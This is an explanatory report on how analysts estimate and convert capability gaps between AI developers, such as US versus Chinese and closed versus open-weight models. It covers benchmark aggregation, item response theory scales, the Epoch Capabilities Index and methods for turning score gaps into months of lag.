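# Estimating Capability Gaps Between AI Developers and Stating How Uncertain the Estimates Are

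## What a capability gap is and which gaps are estimated

A capability gap between AI developers is the difference in what their best AI models can do. Analysts express it as a difference in test scores or as a length of time, such as one company being six months behind another. People cite such figures in policy debates. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, held that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month mattered, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead. Qian discusses that argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

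Estimates of the size of the lead also differ. In 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical review of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best US one. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months.

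These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Mozilla's figure covers models that anyone can download, whatever country they come from. Epoch AI's is an average over several years, while CAISI's describes one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at one moment. A percentage cannot be converted to months without knowing how fast scores rise. Estimates of nearly the same gap can also disagree. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* places CAISI's chart, in which the gap between US and Chinese models widens, beside one from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant. This second kind of disagreement is about measurement, and it is hard to identify until it is clear which gap each estimate describes.

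### Models, frontiers and lags

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might contain a few hundred programming problems and score a model by the share it solves. The frontier is the best score that any model in a defined group had reached by a given date. The group can be a country, such as the US or China, or a single company. A frontier can never fall, even if newer models score lower.

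A model is open-weight if its developer has published the parameters (also called weights), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and users can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface (API).

The score gap is the difference in capability score between two frontiers on the same date. The lag is the gap stated as time, and it can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. The two agree only if both frontiers rise at the same pace. For example, if the leader scores 150 today and gains 1.5 points a month, while the follower scores 141 and gains 1 point a month, the score gap is 9 points. The backward-looking lag is six months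 (9 ÷ 1.5), and the forward-looking lag is nine months (9 ÷ 1) at the follower's present pace. The follower will still be behind after those nine months, because the leader will have reached 163.5 if it also keeps its pace.

The independent analyst yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates the backward-looking lag as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. One of the worked cases is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Readers need both the 3.4-month lag and the nine-point gap to know how recently the leaders were at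 51 and how far ahead they were when GLM-5.2 was released.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, another independent analyst, scaling01 (2026), estimated both lags for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, inferred from results on dozens of benchmarks. Kimi K3's preliminary score matched the US frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend line would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in March 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the wait is a little under eight months, so a forward-looking lag needs a stated starting date.

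Most published lags are backward-looking because the dates needed to calculate them are already on record. A forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research, but it is usually what a person preparing for a new danger wants.

### Developers, countries and kinds of access

Analysts and journalists often confuse three comparisons. The narrowest compares one developer's best model with another's. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These are the leads of individual models, and a developer's lead may last longer because the same company may build the model that takes over.

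A comparison between countries pools all the developers in each country and compares the best of each pool. A country's lag is therefore never longer than that of its best single developer, and it is a poor guide to the gap between any particular pair of companies. On the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the Chinese models, although the United States as a whole was ahead. Assigning a developer to a country also sometimes requires judgment. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

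Comparing open-weight with closed models groups them by access, regardless of nationality. This comparison matters most for misuse. A developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The open-weight lag is therefore roughly how long it takes for a capability that first appeared in a controlled service to become available without anyone controlling its use. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months in early 2026.

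These comparisons overlap because most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours notes, while the leading US companies keep theirs closed. In November 2025, CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the global open-weight frontier. The same model can therefore represent both groups. In July 2026, CAISI used GLM-5.2 to compare China with the United States, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used it to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It is easy to substitute one comparison for the other, as Tom's Hardware did when it started from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and then described the gap between "Eastern and Western" models as growing from three to six months to nine.

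The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag diverge when a Chinese company keeps a strong model closed or a US company releases one with open weights. Both have happened, but neither changed the estimates much. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was available only through an API, scored 145.28, almost the same as the 145.26 of Alibaba's best open-weight model. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scored only 139.64. If Qwen3-Max had scored ten points higher, the Chinese lag would have shrunk and the open-weight lag would not have changed. An equally strong gpt-oss-120b would have shrunk only the open-weight lag.

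### Choices that fix the question

Before collecting data, an analyst has to decide whose models to compare, whether to count unreleased ones, which capability to compare them on, which dates to use and how much a model may spend on a task.

Companies use their models internally before they release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 still used the launch date, because nobody outside the companies knows when most other models went into internal use. Training ends even earlier, but that date is usually harder to find. Using the same event for both models matters most, because an analyst who dates the leader's model from internal use and the follower's from public release overstates the lag. Open-weight models add another date, since their weights may be published after launch.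 Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

An estimate of the gap also depends on the day it is made. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. The models that had newly ranked above it came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Because the best available capabilities advance in jumps, an estimate made in the week after a follower's release will tend to make the gap look smaller than it usually is, and one made just before the release will tend to make it look larger.

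The estimated gap can change by months depending on which capability is measured. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, but on cyber tasks (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software) it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. AISI tested narrow cyber tasks and long simulated attacks separately. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in the simulated attacks, so AISI gave a range of four to seven months.

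Kimi K3 showed the opposite difference. It came close to the top of a general index, but in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) it reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. Measuring "overall" capability still requires a choice of tasks, because every overall index has its own mixture. scaling01 put Kimi K3's backward-looking lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. An analyst worried about cyberattacks should probably use cyber results instead of either index.

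Published estimates most easily leave out how they treat cost. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation firm Vals AI had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so by that measure most of the models show no gap. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max did the job for $4.08, OpenAI's economy model GPT 5.6 Luna for $4.35, Kimi K3 for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. With $10 to spend, neither Kimi K3 nor Fable 5 would have finished. A single easy task cannot rank models, but spending limits also affect results on hard tasks, where a model that is allowed to work longer often solves more. To address this, CAISI controls how much text models may process per task. This makes the comparison fairer, but the dollar costs can still differ because developers charge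 different prices for the same amount of text.

Whichever test or date is used, the size of a gap also depends on whether it counts progress that came from following the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow closely on US work, for example by training on the outputs of US models. The longer figure estimates what Chinese developers could have done alone rather than what their models can do, so it suits a different decision than the shorter one.

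### The evidence and who publishes estimates

Estimates draw on three kinds of evidence: benchmark results, resources such as investment and computing power, and expert judgement. Benchmarks measure results so far, while resources may or may not turn into results later. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet puts Chinese models only about six months behind. Resources are also easy to misread. Qian observes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that this helps little while it lacks the advanced chips to use it. Experts can judge what neither benchmarks nor resources show, such as the strength of unreleased models or how much a follower depends on the leader, but their judgements differ widely. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at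 a couple of weeks in its headline. It reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had concluded that Kimi K3 overturned the usual view of a six-to-eight-month lag. However, scaling01 placed the same model more than four months back.

Epoch AI publishes the widest range of estimates. Its *Open-weight models* lists separate lags for general capability, cyber tasks and reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI is officially responsible for evaluating Chinese models and assessing the state of international competition in AI. According to The Decoder, it probably has a political agenda of its own, but it also has access that outsiders lack. CAISI and Britain's AISI have tested US models with some safeguards switched off, which gives a better view of the models' capabilities. AISI's published lag figures cover open-weight models and cyber tasks. Stanford's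 AI Index appears once a year, so its figure can be several models out of date by the time someone quotes it, whereas Artificial Analysis updates its ranking as models come out. Independent analysts such as scaling01 and yaroslavvb mostly rework other people's scores, but they are quick. For example, scaling01 had a first estimate for Kimi K3 about a day after its release, before Epoch AI had published an ECI score for it.

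## Putting different models on one capability scale

To calculate a score gap, an analyst needs both models' scores on the same scale. A difference of ten percentage points can mean a large difference in capability on one benchmark and almost none on another, so analysts convert benchmark results into a common score, either by averaging them with chosen weights or by fitting a statistical model to them. The choice of method can change the size of the gap considerably.

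### Why percentages cannot simply be subtracted

A comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks, which CAISI published in May 2026, illustrates the problem. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, both scored 96%. Both models were near the ceiling of that test, so it could hardly have separated them even if one was much better at mathematics. The average difference therefore depends on which benchmarks are included. It is about 14 percentage points over all nine and about 21 without the three mathematics tests.

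Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even the best models below 100%. Between these limits, going from 40% to 50% may take far more improvement on one test than on another, because the tests differ in difficulty.

Many pairs of models also have no useful test in common. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. A test that separated the models of 2023 is therefore usually too easy for those of 2026. Results can be missing even within one study. For example, technical problems left CAISI without a score for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

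The 2.7% gap between the best US and Chinese models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from votes on the website Arena, not from test results. Arena's users compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In March 2026 the best US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where Arena sets the scale. If Arena had set every rating 1,000 points lower, the same votes would give a gap of 8.4%.

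The 39-point gap is easier to interpret than the percentage. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by d points wins a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 39-point lead gives about 56%, so voters would prefer the US model's answer slightly more often than the Chinese model's. This may help a company choose a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about difficult or dangerous tasks, which voters on a public website may rarely try. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

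Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June 2026 is harder to interpret. The Next Web reports that the gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. Its article refers to "top AI benchmarks" and mentions LiveBench, a ranking of language models, but does not define the percentage. If the leader scores 80% on a test and the follower 75%, the gap could be reported as 5 percentage points or as 6.25% of the leader's score. Even with a definition, a fall from 9% to 6% could mean that Chinese models had improved faster or that the leaders had little room left to improve on the tests. The Stanford and Bloomberg percentages should not be compared with each other, and neither is a general measure of capability.

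### Weighted averages

The simplest common scale is a weighted average of test scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 uses nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, categories and weights.

The index depends more on agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task, than its category names suggest. Coding counts for 25%, but the knowledge work and science categories also contain agentic tests. One of these tests, AA-Briefcase, has models work through business projects with thousands of source files and counts for 15% by itself. Agentic and coding tests together make up 60% of the index. In version 4.1, from June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave such tests 58% of the weight. The agent and coding categories of version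 4.3, from September, added up to 50%.

Weights like these can determine how large a gap looks. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cover five domains. With equal weight on each domain, the average gap is 20 percentage points. Using the same test runs, an analyst who counted only mathematics and science would get a gap of less than 4 points, and one who counted only cyber tasks and abstract reasoning would get a gap of 36 points.

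A test's effect on an index also depends on how its results are rescaled, which the table of percentage weights does not show. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points adds 0.1 to the test score. At a 15% weight, that adds 1.5 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points.

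New versions change the scores too. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 points to 50 with version 4.0 because the new tests were harder. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June 2026, but Artificial Analysis gave it 50 in version 4.3. An analyst who compared one model's June score with another's September score would be measuring the change in the tests as well as the gap between the models.

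scaling01 objects that people choose the weights by hand and that the index ignores how difficult or informative each test is. A point on an easy test is worth as much as a point on a hard test with the same weight. However, scaling01 accepts that the rankings agree well with users' experience and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems a fair description. A weighted average suits someone who knows which tasks matter and how much, but such a person should set the weights for those tasks rather than take them from a general index.

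### CAISI's scale

CAISI instead uses item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In CAISI's version the test-takers are AI models and the questions are individual benchmark tasks. Each model i has a latent capability θi, each task j has a difficulty δj, and the chance that the model solves the task is

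σ(θi − δj) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Specialists call this a one-parameter (1PL) model because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Model i's odds on task j are e^(θi − δj). Dividing these by model k's odds on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θi − θk), which depends only on the difference between the two models' capabilities. If the 1PL model is right, this odds ratio is the same for every task, which is why models that attempted different tasks can share a scale.

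CAISI multiplies the capabilities by a constant to get scores that look like Elo ratings. On this scale, as CAISI explains in its assessment of GLM-5.2, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points gives an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 14 and its chance of success is about 7%. The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives:

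| GPT-5.5's chance of success | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 9 |

The same capability gap can therefore appear as a difference of 9 or 51 percentage points, depending on how hard the tasks are. This is the main reason for using the scale instead of percentages.

The ratio of 14 applies to a single task and does not carry over to the total score on a benchmark. In CAISI's results, the odds ratios calculated from whole-benchmark percentages are much smaller. The largest is about 5, on the cyber test CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the ratio is only 1.5. (The ratio cannot be calculated for one of the mathematics tests, on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%.)

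Ratios below 14 are expected when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and have a 50% and a 7% chance, respectively, of solving each of the rest. Their total scores would be 50% and about 36%, an odds ratio of 1.8. But the low ratios could also mean that the gap really is smaller on some kinds of task than on others, contrary to the 1PL model. Total scores cannot distinguish the two explanations. CAISI says it chose the 1PL model because it is simple and predicts results well.

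CAISI also has to decide how much each benchmark counts. If every task counted equally, CTF-Archive-Diamond, with its 285 tasks, would outweigh a 30-question mathematics test almost ten to one. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, which is a reasonable default. For readers who are mainly worried about cyberattacks, CAISI fits a separate IRT model to the cyber tests alone. A 400-point difference on that scale also means a tenfold difference in odds, but cyber scores can't be compared with overall scores.

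CAISI limits how much text a model may process with a budget of weighted tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Each token the model writes counts in full, each unique token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts a further 2%. The limit is 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI also runs the models with the same agent software, so differences in tools do not appear as differences between models.

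IRT can deal with some missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted IRT model to estimate that DeepSeek's model would score 32% on the whole set. CAISI also keeps results from older benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU Pro, to help place earlier models on the same scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI can use results for individual tasks because it runs its own tests. For many benchmarks, only total scores are available. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

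σ(αb(Cm − Db)),

where Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty and αb is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Slopes differ mainly because some benchmarks contain tasks of similar difficulty and others a wide range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty detect small differences between models near that level, but none elsewhere. If the same number of questions covers a wide range, the test can rank many more models, but less precisely. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the abstract reasoning test that CAISI uses. Its slope is 0.21, and the expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. The other is WeirdML, a machine-learning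 test with a slope of 0.08, where the expected score rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

The odds ratio for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by a little more than 2 on WeirdML. The extra parameter allows a closer fit to the data but makes it harder to explain what a gap means in practice. To do that, an analyst has to choose a benchmark and use the formula to calculate both models' expected scores.

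Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. For example, suppose all slopes are 1. An old model, A, scores 50% on test 1. A newer model, B, scores 88% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. The newest model, C, has taken only test 2 and scores 73%. According to the formula, A's capability equals the difficulty of test 1, and B's is 2 units above it. B's capability is 1 unit below the difficulty of test 2, and C's is 1 unit above it. C is therefore 2 units more capable than B and 4 units more capable than A.

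In this example, the comparison depends on B. If B had an unlucky run and scored 18% on test 2, the method would estimate that test to be half a unit harder and put C 4.5 units above A. More overlap reduces this risk. Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

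The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten points, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A percentage gap in ECI scores would therefore be as arbitrary as Stanford's 2.7%.

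Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Both scores used to calculate a gap should therefore come from the same edition of the index.

### Checks on the index

Ho and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted results outside the index, using time horizons from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. They fitted a straight line between capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

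The same exercise with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the combined score, but each covered at most 13 models, around half as many as the combined score. FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, reached 0.97 with about ten models. High values are much easier to get with so few models, so these results are fairly good evidence that combining benchmarks helps.

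The fit is weaker evidence that the index can measure a small gap. The models in the comparison came out over several years, and newer models generally do better on both measures. Much of the fit could come from this shared trend, even if the index were poor at separating two models released in the same month. The test would also be less independent today, because METR's time horizons are now among the inputs listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

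Ho and colleagues also think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where a large change in capability barely affects the score. Unfortunately, these benchmarks also have the most room to separate the best models.

### Whether one number is enough

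CAISI's scale and the ECI both assume that a single number describes a model's ability. A weighted average does not need this assumption, but people make it when they use the average as a measure of general capability. No one believes it is literally true. The defence is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.81 between the scores their method predicted and the actual scores. They also describe Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two underlying factors accounted for most of the variation between models. The first was roughly the general capability that the ECI measures.

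The second was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models that Burnham called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. The average can therefore predict most scores well and still be wrong about a particular ability that matters to the reader.

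Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a partial remedy. It keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark but estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software results alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost none. The general ECI is therefore only indirect evidence about a gap in cyber capability. Finding out how far gaps differ between domains requires checking the benchmark results.

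Two indices can also be strongly correlated overall and still give different estimates of a particular gap. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI at 158.3 from its Artificial Analysis index score, using the strong correlation between the two indices. A preliminary calculation from the model's own benchmark results gave 155.5. Claude Fable 5's ECI was 160, so the gap was 1.7 points by the first method and 4.5 by the second. A difference of about three points matters little on a chart that covers several years of progress, but here it more than doubles the estimated gap.

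The choice of benchmarks affects the result even when no one sets weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a related problem. If most of the new, difficult benchmarks test coding, a model that is especially good at coding will rise on the general scale, partly because the meaning of "general" has shifted towards coding. The gap between two developers could therefore widen without any change in their models.

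The same essay questions whether equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But these distances depend on the S-curve that the method assumes, and other curves can fit the data about as well. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the results would determine only the order of the models. CAISI's points have a clearer meaning because they describe the odds of solving a task, though having fourteen times the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly does not make a model fourteen times better at mathematics.

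According to the essay, a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, since the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. That supports using the ECI for long-run charts, but a gap between two leading models is a small part of the scale, where the choice of curve matters most. The order of the models is safer to rely on than the number of points between them. A backward-looking lag is also less sensitive to the choice of curve, because it depends on when the leader first passed the follower's level, and stretching the scale does not change that date.

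## Converting scores into months of lag

To convert a score gap into a backward-looking lag, an analyst must find the date on which the leader had the follower's current score. Usually no such date exists, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. The frontier therefore rises in steps, and the follower's score nearly always falls between two steps. Analysts can bracket the date between two releases, interpolate between those releases, compare trend lines, or measure how long the follower takes to pass a series of fixed scores. These methods can give answers months apart on the same data.

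### Brackets and interpolation

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. In the scores that Epoch AI published that May, it has an ECI of 151.6. The leader's nearest model above it is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The nearest one below is OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October 2025, which had 150.3 in the table that Epoch AI published for late 2025. (Mixing editions does little harm here, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 in both and Gemini 3 Pro's score moved by only half a point.)

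Kimi K2.6 came out 6.4 months after GPT-5 Pro, which was slightly worse, and 5.0 months after Gemini 3 Pro, which was slightly better. This puts its lag between 5.0 and 6.4 months. Many published lags use only the short end of such a range. For example, yaroslavvb's formula counts from the first closed model to score at least as high as the follower.

Interpolation picks a date inside the bracket by assuming that the leader improved at a steady rate between the two releases. If the lower model has score S₁ and release date T₁, the upper model has S₂ and T₂, and the follower scores S, the estimated date is

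T = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (S − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁).

Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 is about 40% of the way from GPT-5 Pro's score to Gemini 3 Pro's, and those two models were released 42 days apart. Interpolation therefore puts the US at 151.6 about 17 days after GPT-5 Pro's release, on 24 October 2025, which gives a lag of 5.8 months. No US model with that score was available to use on that date. The estimate assumes only that US developers were gradually approaching it between the two releases.

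Reporting the lag to a tenth of a month overstates its precision. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. An analyst who ignored this difference would use GPT-5 as the lower model, and the bracket would widen to between 5.0 and 8.4 months. The interpolated lag would then be 6.8 months, a month longer, with no change to Kimi K2.6 or Gemini 3 Pro.

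### Trend lines

A trend line uses the whole history of releases instead of the two nearest models. The analyst fits one line to the scores of the leader's successive best models and another to the follower's. Let L and F be the heights of the two lines on the date of the estimate, and b_L and b_F their slopes in points per month. Then

backward-looking lag = (L − F) / b_L

forward-looking lag = (L − F) / b_F.

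If the slopes differ, the backward-looking lag changes by 1 − b_F/b_L months every month. For example, if the leader gains 1.5 points a month and the follower gains 1, the lag grows by a third of a month each month.

scaling01 prefers this procedure because it favours neither side and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Its weakness, as scaling01 acknowledges, is that a line hides sudden changes of pace. scaling01 counts one or two such changes in about five years. The clear one came in the third quarter of 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The more doubtful one came in November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made long agentic tasks more practical.

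The first change greatly affects the conversion from points to months. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 8 points is about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. A single line fitted to both periods would have a slope between these two rates and would fit neither period well.

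Many analysts take a shortcut and divide the score gap between two actual models by the leader's slope. At release, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model in Epoch AI's table. That is a lag of 5.3 months at 14 points a year, or 4.9 months at 15. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points and raised the shortcut's estimate to 6.6 months. The bracket did not change, because it depends on when the leader passed 151.6, not on its progress since then. Both methods are valid, but anyone comparing two lags needs to know how each was calculated.

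### Threshold crossing

The remaining procedure turns the calculation around. The analyst chooses a series of scores, notes when the leader first reached each one, and counts the months until the follower did. Applied to closed and open-weight models in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, it gives:

| ECI score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), 28 May 2025 | 5.3 |
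| 146 | o3, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7.5 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 |
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | none by 28 May 2026 | more than 6.3 |

Kimi K2.6 passed 150 and 151 on the same day, but the lag at 150 is 3.4 months longer because GPT-5 reached 150 that long before any model reached 151. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored 145.8 in July 2025, so a threshold of 145.5 instead of 146 would have given a lag of 3.3 months instead of 7.5. An analyst should therefore fix many evenly spaced thresholds in advance and average the lags. If the same two models are first at several neighbouring thresholds, the analyst should count that pair once, or a single large jump will dominate the average.

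Open-weight models had not yet reached 153, the threshold in the last row, so the final lag was unknown. Leaving the row out would make open-weight models look quicker than they are, because only the thresholds they had already passed would count. One solution is to assign each finished lag to the follower's release date, so that the average describes only the gaps that followers have recently closed.

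Threshold crossing does not need a composite index. It works on one benchmark at a time, with a threshold at every 5%, for instance, so an analyst can compare public tests with private ones. But it relies on the right models having been tested on each benchmark. If the first open-weight model that could have passed a threshold was never tested, the measured lag is too long. Luck also tends to make the lag look longer. The first model to pass a threshold is more likely than others to have had a lucky run, and the closed group usually has more models tested, and so more chances at one.

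### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI's best-known lag estimates are averages over many days. To compare China with the United States, it took the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and counted back to the last day on which the best US model was no better. It treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

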